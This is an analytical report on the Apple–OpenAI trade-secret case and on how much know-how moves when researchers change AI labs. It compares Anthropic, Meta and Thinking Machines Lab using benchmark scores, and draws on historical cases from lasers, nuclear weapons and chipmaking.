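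- He postponed every request for "Apple Originated Information" because the term was "amorphous", and gave Apple five days to propose a narrower one.

OpenAI had objected that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files. Davila called this "not entirely frivolous", but noted that Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary list of its secrets.

Davila did not decide whether anyone had destroyed evidence. Apple's expert had concluded that in June Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored", which can erase them, and then to use them more. The defendants answered that Apple did not claim Liu or Peng had deleted or restored anything. Their expert reported no sign that Liu had used an Apple file with any AI platform, but that finding does not address a claim about a circuit simulator. Davila nevertheless found Apple's concern that logs might disappear "well-taken".

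At a hearing the next day, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, Claims Journal reports, but that inspecting every device and repository containing Apple's secrets sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would need to inspect only a few people's devices: "They don't have 400 bad apples, your honor, they have a few bad apples". This concession was sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with Apple's claim that OpenAI's hardware business is "rotten to its core".

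Davila never issued the injunction. *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that OpenAI volunteered at the hearing not to use the disputed material while the case continues. OpenAI also agreed to make forensic images (complete copies) of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The parties signed a written agreement on October 15, and Davila approved it the next day. Under its terms, as summarised in the Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the defendants may not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information or destroy evidence. They had 14 days to give Apple's expert images of devices and accounts holding Apple's information. The order declared Apple's request for an injunction moot.

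Apple therefore got most of what it asked for, but without a finding that anyone had taken a secret. The promise barely restricts OpenAI if, as the company says, it has no use for Apple's information. The promise also leaves Liu and Tan free to work on OpenAI's devices. Nobody can inspect or return what Tan learned in 24 years of designing Apple's products, and much of it is tacit knowledge that he may lawfully use.

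### OpenAI's accusation against Apple

A few hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), which covers both companies' filings. OpenAI said a former employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. He had joined OpenAI from Apple and returned there after six months. The files allegedly included detailed images, manufacturing data, supplier information and reports on how OpenAI coats and seals components. He allegedly sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on June 2, his last day. OpenAI also said he had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives.

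Apple answered the same day that, as of October 12, it had not been able to find any OpenAI confidential information. It accused OpenAI of trying to distract from the evidence against its own employees. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly bring counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Davila has made no finding on the accusation.

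Even if it is true, it does not excuse anything OpenAI did, but it does show how little a company may notice when someone leaves. OpenAI said it learned of the files only through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit, more than four months after the man's last day. xAI had taken 17 days to discover Li's alleged copying. The presentation could also put OpenAI in xAI's former position, because OpenAI would have to show what the Apple executives heard and whether they knew it was secret.

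### The case since mid-October

In late October Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). He also set a schedule under which the companies will not face off until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

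Apple then set out how and when it believes OpenAI took its secrets, in a filing that AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI* (2026) reported on November 30. Dent's *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple now claims 481 secrets. That number will probably fall, as it did for Waymo, whose list shrank from 121 to eight before trial.

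No ruling from November or the first days of December 2026 appears to be public, including any decision on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

### Where Apple's allegations go further than xAI's

The two cases have the same defendant, statute and federal district, and both involve interviews and copied files. The table compares what each plaintiff alleged about OpenAI.

| Question | xAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|
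| What did OpenAI ask candidates for? | A presentation on an earlier project, covering "technical aspects" | Slides, design files, prototypes, "actual parts" and the plan for an unannounced product |
| Could the interviewers recognise a secret? | They were experts, but had not necessarily worked at xAI | Tan and others had worked at Apple and knew its code names |
| When did the copying take place? | Before the engineers started at OpenAI | In Liu's case, while he worked there |
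| Did OpenAI use anything? | No specific allegation | A supplier carried out Apple's metal finishing for it; Liu simulated an Apple circuit |
| Did OpenAI help recruits avoid detection? | A recruiter used an encrypted app | It gave them Apple's own exit procedures and advice on leaving |

The second row addresses the objection that defeated xAI's final complaint, which was that Lin could not assume OpenAI's interviewers knew which of Li's methods xAI kept secret. Tan had signed Apple's confidentiality agreement and supervised some of its most secret products, so he could hardly claim not to know what Apple kept secret. A lab that wants to avoid liability might therefore keep a rival's former employees out of interviews with their old colleagues, even though those employees are best able to judge the candidates.

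The third and fourth rows probably matter even more, because xAI's theory of vicarious liability failed on these two points. Apple alleges both access and use during Liu's employment. But Apple described the simulation in August, after filing its complaint. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint, so the metal finishing allegation is more useful for that motion.

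The exit advice is weaker evidence. It suggests that OpenAI expected Apple to investigate the people OpenAI recruited, but OpenAI could have expected that without wanting them to take anything.

These differences may not be enough for Apple to win. Davila has not yet ruled on the motion to dismiss, and another judge might weigh the same facts differently. But Apple has already obtained OpenAI's interview guides and access to its employees' devices, while xAI lost its suit before seeing any of OpenAI's internal records. Apple most likely got this access because its allegations were more specific than xAI's and because evidence might otherwise have disappeared.

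### Metal finishes and training recipes

An AI lab bringing a similar claim could not copy all of Apple's approach, because Apple's secrets concern device hardware and suppliers. Once OpenAI sells a device, Apple can buy one, take it apart and examine the metal under a microscope for evidence. Waymo guessed wrong about Uber's lidar, which suggests that such comparisons are less reliable before the product is available. Nobody can take a language model apart to find the mixture of data used to train it. A hardware company also relies on outside factories, whose staff can testify, whereas an AI lab can keep nearly all of its training work in-house.

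Even in hardware, what OpenAI gained is unclear. Apple says a competitor with its secrets could skip years of research, and points to the hundreds of billions of dollars it has invested. Like xAI's billions, that figure measures what the owner spent, not what the competitor saved. OpenAI had confirmed its first prototypes by November 2025, two months before Liu joined, so his downloads cannot have contributed to them. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI's first product will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker, which people at the company consider different from anything Apple plans to release. Apple's methods for circuit boards or metal finishes could still have saved OpenAI time on such a device.

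The evidence against Liu would carry over to an AI lab more easily, because none of it came from a finished product. Apple found messages on its own laptops and a file that had synchronised from his new computer to his old one. An engineer who opened her old lab's configuration file at her new job could leave the same kind of evidence. The nearest equivalent of "actual parts" would be a recruiter asking her to bring the loss curves from her last training run. If she read that request on her old lab's laptop, the lab would have the evidence of inducement that xAI lacked.

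## Teams that moved without a lawsuit: Anthropic's founders, Meta's recruits and Thinking Machines Lab

Most researchers who change labs never appear in a court filing. No lawsuit seems to have followed when OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, when Meta hired researchers from several rivals in 2025, or when members of Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in January 2026. So nobody has had to produce server logs or private messages from these moves. But Anthropic and Meta later released models that outsiders have tested, which gives some evidence of what each company achieved with the people it gained.

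That evidence is hard to interpret because know-how is only one of the things that changed. A group that leaves a leading lab attracts investors, and a company rich enough to hire such a group is usually buying chips and data as well. Some of the methods the recruits know will already be published when they start. They also write code and run experiments, which equally able researchers could do without knowing anything about a competitor.

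### Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, announced at the end of 2020 that he was leaving. He founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Both siblings had worked on GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI's reputation, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, it listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, scaling laws and learning from human preferences. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how far a model's error will fall as its builders add computing power, data and parameters (the model's internal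 numbers). Learning from human preferences later became a standard part of post-training.

Much of this was already public. OpenAI had published the scaling laws in 2020, along with a paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size and the proportions of its training data. The founders' advantage lay in what such papers leave out, including how to keep a large training run going for weeks and which promising ideas had failed.

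Anthropic's founders seem to have put their know-how to use quickly. In December 2021, about a year after Amodei's announcement, Anthropic's researchers published work on a language model with 52 billion parameters. This was smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but large for a company with a few dozen employees. Anthropic released nothing to the public until 2023, so it is hard for outsiders to say exactly when it matched GPT-3.

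Later models are easier to compare. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on it. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scores 119.5, which is still behind the 126.0 of GPT-4, released that March by OpenAI, the founders' old employer. Claude 2 scores higher than Meta's Llama 2, which was released a week later and scores 113.1, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was released five months later and scores 116.9.

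Google and Meta had read the same papers as everyone else and owned far more chips than Anthropic, then a two-year-old start-up, yet their models scored lower. This is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's founders knew something useful that was not in the papers. But Epoch estimates that Meta trained Llama 2 with about a fifth of the computing power that Anthropic used for Claude 2. Google also had a larger Gemini model on the way, and the error ranges for Claude 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro overlap.

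Computing power may also explain why Anthropic trailed OpenAI. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about five times as much for GPT-4 as Anthropic did for Claude 2, though it calls the Claude 2 figure speculative. Anthropic caught up in June 2024, three years after the funding announcement, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model scores 130.0, against 129.3 for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released that August. Epoch estimates, again speculatively, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took slightly more computing power than GPT-4. If these figures are roughly right, the founders' experience brought Anthropic to within a few points of GPT-4, but the company drew level only when it could afford a training run of the same size.

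Investors paid for those runs. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and joined by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Tech Brew calculated that this was 6.5 times the average for a round of that kind. Anthropic said it would spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, and it raised another $580 million in its next round. The first investors were backing a company with no product, so they were presumably betting on the founders' record at OpenAI. This makes it hard to separate the effect of people from that of computing power, since the people were the reason Anthropic could pay for it. But the founders' reputation was distinct from their know-how, and a team with the same knowledge and less famous names might never have raised the money to use it.

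The founders' knowledge of OpenAI's methods must also have gone out of date. They left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they could not have known from their time there how it was made. By 2024 Anthropic had hired many other people and run years of its own experiments. Tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, was more likely to still be useful than any particular setting from GPT-3's training recipe.

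### Whom Meta hired, and for how much

Meta already had data centres, a large research staff and a widely used series of models called Llama. But Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, and senior researchers were leaving, as Reuters (2025) reported. Mark Zuckerberg responded by setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruiting staff for it from competitors.

Mark Zuckerberg announced at the end of June 2025 that Meta had hired 11 researchers. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) lists seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the AI hardware company Sesame. *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At* (Palazzolo and Huang) gives the team's size at the time as two executives and 14 researchers. The executives were Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub.

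Several of the recruits had recently built the kind of model that Meta lacked. The Decoder describes Hongyu Ren as a co-developer of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Shengjia Zhao had helped develop ChatGPT and GPT-4. Jack Rae had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind, and on Chinchilla, a model whose published results changed how labs split computing power between model size and training data. The recruit from Anthropic, Joel Pobar, had previously spent more than a decade at Meta, so he also brought back knowledge of Meta's own systems.

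The most quoted figure for Meta's pay offers comes from Sam Altman, who said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million (Fortune, 2025). The figure needs some caution because Altman runs OpenAI, which was losing the people, and because offers may differ from what anyone accepted. Palazzolo and Huang thought the recruits would probably cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars altogether. Meta also invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI as part of the deal that brought Wang.

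Scale had sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as Meta. Its staff presumably knew what kinds of data those companies had ordered, and a competitor could infer something about their training recipes from that. Scale's contracts would normally require it to keep such information confidential, and nobody appears to have shown that any of it reached Meta.

Some staff left the new organisation within about two months. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) questioned whether Zuckerberg could keep the team he had assembled. According to Techyes, which reposted the article, those leaving included Rohan Varma and Chaya Nayak, Meta's director of product management for generative AI, who went to OpenAI. Both worked in the wider organisation rather than in TBD Lab, a smaller group within it, so their departures are not evidence that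 Meta was losing the researchers it had just hired. A recruit who left that soon would take her labour and most of her tacit knowledge with her, but Meta would keep any facts she had told colleagues.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, nine months after the hires. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the model 52 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of a set of benchmarks the firm runs. Only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two Llama 4 models Meta had released a year earlier, had scored 18.

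The recruits shouldn't be credited with the whole 34-point increase, because Muse Spark is a reasoning model and Maverick wasn't. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) shows that reasoning models already held all the highest places on the index by the time Meta released Llama 4. On Epoch's scale, Maverick trailed OpenAI's o3 by 14 points but trailed GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model without reasoning, by fewer than 5. About two-thirds of Meta's deficit was therefore due to reasoning.

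Meta could have learned how to train a reasoning model without hiring anyone. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek had started from its own V3, which has the same Epoch score as Llama 4 Maverick, 133.1. R1 scores 139.9, so a published method had added nearly 7 points to a model at Maverick's level within a month of V3's release.

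All the leading companies also improved their models during the year Meta was rebuilding. The next table gives Epoch's scores for one strong model from each company near the start and end of that year.

| Company | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Gain, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.1 | Muse Spark, 155.1 | 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 142.0 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.2 | 14 |
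| OpenAI | o3, 147.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 12 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | 12 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, 139.7 | Qwen 3.6 Max, 150.2 | 10 |

Meta gained 8 to 12 points more than the other four, but it was the only one that didn't already have a reasoning model at the start. If adding reasoning was worth 7 points to Meta, as it was to DeepSeek, then the recruits, extra computing power, money and data together account for the remaining 1 to 5 points. Even 5 points would be a worthwhile gain, more than half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But Epoch's error range for Muse Spark is about 12 points wide, so the true remainder could easily be zero.

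The calculation may also understate the recruits' contribution. Meta released Llama 4 without reasoning more than two months after DeepSeek published its method, so reading the paper may not have been enough. If Meta could apply the method well because of Ren and his colleagues, they deserve credit for some of the 7 points. Meta had also been losing ground, so without the hires it might have gained less than its competitors that year.

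However, April 2025 was an unusually bad moment for Meta, so measuring from it exaggerates the recovery. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, scores 129.1, within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the old team was close to the front nine months before Llama 4. Epoch estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with about 17 times as much computing power as Maverick. Part of the new team's apparent effect may be Meta returning to the position its resources would normally have given it.

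### Larger data centres and cheaper training

In *Muse Wonder* (2026), the announcement of its strongest models so far, Meta explains its progress mainly in terms of computing power. It says it rebuilt its AI work from the ground up over 14 months and trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. It also says Muse Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better than earlier Muse models because it builds on a larger base model, the text predictor a lab has before post-training.

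Meta reached the conclusion by comparing Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when Meta let them think for longer. But when the two scored the same on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full, the larger model, did better on the untargeted ones. The comparison can't show who deserves the credit, though recruits who had designed large models and kept their training stable at OpenAI or Google would have known how to do the same at Meta.

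Meta's claim about Muse Spark is better evidence of know-how. According to VentureBeat, Meta said the model reached its reasoning ability with less than a tenth of the computing power that Llama 4 Maverick took. A reduction of that kind has to come from a better training recipe or better data, because adding chips cannot produce it. VentureBeat attributes it to a penalty that Meta applied during reinforcement learning when the model reasoned for longer than necessary, which teaches the model to solve hard problems in fewer steps.

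The source of Meta's better recipe is less clear. The recruits may have remembered parts of it from their previous labs or worked it out at Meta, and some of it had probably appeared in papers. Meta's existing staff also had a year to improve their methods. A tenfold saving in one year would be large for the industry, but Maverick was a weak starting point, and Meta measured the saving itself.

### Muse Wonder on a harder test

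In the summer of 2026, Meta seemed to have caught up almost completely. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the model's strongest version a score of 62, behind only Anthropic's models, the best of which scored 66. Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October, and LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) ranked them level on paper with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but below Opus 5.5.

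Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September but has 37 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*. That 25-point drop greatly overstates any decline in Meta's standing among its competitors.

It did fall, however. Muse Wonder scores 44 on the new version, and the same firm gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November. Gemini 4 Argon had 50 in late October and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 46. Muse Wonder Full might narrow the gap, but the firm still listed no overall score for it in early December. In October it took first place on one of the index's nine tests, a test of reasoning about professional documents, with 33 percent.

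One reason for the change may be that 60 percent of the new index uses questions or answers that labs cannot see in advance. The best models from companies behind the leaders generally lost ground. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12 in the new version, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Followers can often see which tasks the leaders do well and train for those, but it is harder to prepare for tasks that nobody has announced.

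Any judgment of how well Meta's hiring worked therefore depends heavily on the test. On the old index, Meta had nearly caught up with the leaders within 14 months. On the new one, its highest-scoring model is 21 points behind Anthropic's, after one of the industry's most expensive recruiting rounds ever. The recruits had left their former labs more than a year before that score, so what they remembered of those labs' methods was at least a generation old by then, though their skills would have stayed useful for longer.

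### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab started with a team, whereas Meta already had computing power and paid to recruit one. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched the company in early 2025 with a group that included several former colleagues. Within months it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*. Investors were paying largely for the founders' experience, as they had at Anthropic, but they paid 16 times as much.

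The sum is still small compared with Meta's spending. A data centre on the scale of Prometheus costs tens of billions of dollars, and Zuckerberg has spoken of investing "hundreds of billions" over the long term. If know-how were almost all a lab needed, Thinking Machines should have come close to the leading labs despite having less money. It had not visibly done so by late October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places on the new index and a Google model was sixth.

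In November Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 20. It is a small model, so the score does not show the best the company can do. Artificial Analysis found it among the most capable models for the number of parameters it uses at a time. The firm calls the design a looped transformer because it passes information through the same layers repeatedly instead of using new layers for each step. Getting a good result from a small model is a sign of skill, and one would expect it from a company with experienced researchers and a limited supply of chips.

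The company also kept losing the people who were supposed to be its advantage. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was taking back Barret Zoph, the start-up's former chief technology officer, along with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Zoph and Metz were co-founders, and Schoenholz belonged to the founding team (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, there were reports a day after the announcement that at least two more employees were involved.

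Zoph's departure was hostile. Gizmodo reported the order of events. On a Monday he told Murati that he was considering leaving, according to a memo by Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business. Murati dismissed him that Wednesday and announced it on X. About an hour later, Simo posted that Zoph was rejoining OpenAI and that the move had been "in the works for several weeks". Tech reporter Kylie Robison, citing unnamed sources, wrote that he was dismissed for "unethical conduct". Other sources close to Thinking Machines told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors.

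That allegation remains unproven. Its sources are anonymous and on Thinking Machines' side. The published accounts do not specify what he is supposed to have shared or with whom, though The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* says OpenAI would be the obvious candidate. Thinking Machines does not appear to have sued him or OpenAI.

In her memo, Simo referred to reports that Thinking Machines had fired Zoph for unethical reasons and wrote, "We do not share these concerns." Her statement rejects the accusation but does not indicate whether OpenAI looked into it or what the company had discussed with Zoph during those weeks. OpenAI was entitled to talk to him about a job, but as chief technology officer of Thinking Machines, he would have known nearly everything about its research plans during the talks.

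It is also unclear how much OpenAI could have learned about Thinking Machines' work that was new to it. The start-up was about a year old and had far less computing power, so OpenAI had probably tried many of the same ideas on a larger scale. The start-up's experiments with unusual designs, including any that had failed, might have been more interesting. The simplest explanation for the hiring is that OpenAI wanted three able researchers who had learned how it operated while working there and could become productive faster than strangers.

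### Labs that caught up without such a hiring round

It is hard to measure what Meta gained from its recruits because no company has the same data centres but no new researchers. Other companies allow a partial comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that four companies had come within ten points of the leading model since early June: Meta, Moonshot AI, Z AI, and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. Moonshot and Z AI are Chinese, and neither is known to have hired a group from American labs on a scale close to Meta's.

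The Chinese labs' progress shows that a lab can get close to the leaders without hiring a team away from them, but not that Meta could have done so. Meta was starting again after a failure, and the Chinese labs may have had other help, such as training on the outputs of American models. They also publish a good deal of their own work, which Meta could read. The four companies made their advances within about six weeks of each other, which suggests that something they shared, perhaps published methods or a new supply of chips, mattered at least as much as anything particular to one of them.

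More examples of famous moves would not help separate the effect of a move from other causes, because the people involved choose when to move. Zuckerberg hired the researchers as part of the same decision that raised Meta's spending on data centres, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart, as they will be at any company that does the same. Founders tend to leave when they expect to raise money. Teams that left a leading lab and achieved nothing attract little attention, so the well-known cases make group moves look more effective than they are on average. Studies of learning through hiring in other industries deal with this by following large numbers of job changes, but there have been too few group moves between AI labs to do the same.

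The labs that lost researchers kept improving their models, which suggests that their know-how did not leave with those researchers. OpenAI trained GPT-4 after Anthropic's founders had gone, and it gained 12 points on Epoch's scale in the year when it lost at least seven researchers to Meta. The lab that makes Grok lost eight people in the summer of 2025, most of them to OpenAI, and a year later it was among the four that had nearly caught up. These labs lost the departing researchers' labour and some of their judgement, but they kept the files and the colleagues who had worked on the same training runs.

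## How much know-how moves with an engineer: evidence from lasers, chips and job records

Nobody has measured how much know-how an AI researcher carries to a new lab. The best evidence comes from other fields, where sociologists, courts and economists have examined laser builders, chip engineers and several hundred million job records. Studies of a few laboratories show what kind of knowledge moved. The statistical studies cover thousands of companies, but their data often record little beyond the job change itself.

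### Laser builders who could not work from papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins used the laser to study how a skill spreads. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed staff at all of them. He later visited the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from. He could judge whether a laboratory had acquired the skill by whether its laser worked.

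Several people he spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

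Secrecy explains part of this. One of the Canadian inventors told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One group's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant, and a member of the Canadian laboratory recognised this only because of his experience. Treating an unimportant detail as essential was just as harmful. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. A British group found the machining impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers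 worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000.

In his study, laboratories could learn the technique without hiring someone who knew it. Only four of the 12 links through which it spread involved a person working at another laboratory for an extended period. Visits and calls were enough in the other eight. Competing AI labs rarely allow such visits, so hiring is one of the few ways they can get the same contact with each other's staff.

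Collins warned that he had picked an untypical field, new enough that few scientists could have learned the skill as students. He also relied on what people remembered. He might have missed a group that had succeeded using only the journals, though a questionnaire to every British physics department, a check of grant applications and a search of citations turned up no such group. Collins later described a similar delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Western physicists spent some years trying to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, and he attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

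A British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. Software, by contrast, can be copied exactly, including the settings whose importance nobody has noticed, so an AI lab with a competitor's complete code, data and configuration files could probably repeat a training run without talking to anyone. Collins's findings apply better to a lab that has only the competitor's published papers, which leave out much of the detail.

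### Skill that disappears when people stop using it

If know-how exists partly in people, an organisation can also lose it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), using interviews with American weapons designers and the history of other countries' bomb programmes. Designers used computer programs that only approximated an explosion, so they had to judge how far to trust the results. They learned to do this from older colleagues and from tests, which the United States had stopped in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the skill, even if it had kept the documents.

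The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the view that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years after the war to test a copy. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, yet took more than five years after deciding in 1947 to build its own bomb, while the Americans had needed about three. But producing plutonium took up much of that time, and neither country could spend as much as the United States had, so the delays can't show how much tacit knowledge was missing.

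A more direct example is from 2009, when the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for American warheads no longer knew how to make a material it had produced in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

An AI lab is unlikely to lose a skill this way through ordinary departures, because colleagues who share it remain. The risk is greater for a skill that only two or three people understand.

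### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Chipmaking is more like AI development than building lasers or bombs is, because a few wealthy companies compete, guard their methods and hire each other's engineers. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The Taiwanese company TSMC has led the industry for most of the past decade.

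Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and was a key figure in its development of FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin of silicon. AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules* reports that he left in 2009 after the company passed him over for promotion. He joined Samsung's chip division in July 2011 and became its chief technology officer. DV Hardware repeats a claim that he was already teaching Samsung employees while his non-compete with TSMC was in force.

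TSMC sued him. In May 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court barred him from working for Samsung in any capacity until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015. According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), the order also forbade him to disclose TSMC's secrets or any information about its research staff, so that Samsung could not use him to recruit those staff.

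Press reports disagree about what the courts found. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* describes a ruling against Samsung, but TSMC had sued Liang. Patterson (2015), in *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung*, wrote that Liang had leaked TSMC secrets, including its 28 nm process. In CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung*, a court spokesman described only what Liang could no longer do. The lower court had acted out of fear for TSMC's secrets, and a judge can have that fear without proof that any particular secret reached Samsung.

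PhoneArena reports that the Supreme Court saw evidence that Samsung's and TSMC's chips grew more alike from the 65 nm generation onward and were extremely similar by 14 and 16 nm. Samsung also reached that last generation first. In January 2015 the brokerage CLSA expected TSMC to miss out on 80 percent of Apple's additional orders because its FinFET process was late, which would cost it more than $1 billion. The Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth considered Liang a big reason for Samsung's lead.

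He can't have been the only reason. Samsung had thousands of engineers and a large research budget, and it could buy most of the same machines as TSMC. Academic researchers had published the basic FinFET design years earlier. Two companies that solve the same physical problem with the same equipment will tend to produce similar chips.

When Liang left in 2009, TSMC was years away from producing 16 nm chips, so he could not have taken the finished process with him. He could have known the early FinFET research, including what had failed, and he knew how to lead a team through a new generation of chips. If his work was decisive at 14 nm, it was probably more because of his judgement than because of stolen details. The ban came too late to prevent this, because by the time the Supreme Court confirmed it, he had been at Samsung for four years and only four months of the ban remained.

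In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, whose most advanced process was then 28 nm. SMIC began mass production at 14 nm about two years later, and in 2023 analysts who took apart a new Huawei phone found a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Liang had left TSMC eight years before joining SMIC, so any TSMC secrets he still remembered were several generations old.

His record at a second company makes it less likely that luck explains his record at the first. But he chose when to move, and he went to companies that were about to spend heavily. The Chinese government was putting large sums into SMIC in those years, and SMIC had employed former TSMC engineers long before he joined. Even with his experience, SMIC remains well behind TSMC. US export controls kept it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon.

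### Lo Wei-jen's move to Intel

TSMC is now pursuing a case against a more senior person, Lo Wei-jen. He worked at Intel for 18 years and then at TSMC for 21, where he helped bring the 5, 3 and 2 nm processes into mass production, according to Lee and Blanchard's *Taiwan Raids Home of Executive in TSMC-Intel Dispute*. He retired from TSMC in 2025 and joined Intel as an executive vice-president that October.

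Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that TSMC sued him on November 25, 2025, citing a non-compete agreement. The company said he was highly likely to use its secrets at Intel or disclose them. According to TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025), TSMC also alleges that before retiring he looked at sensitive information on its 2 nm process and on A14, a later generation. Intel denied the accusations and called such moves a common and healthy part of the industry.

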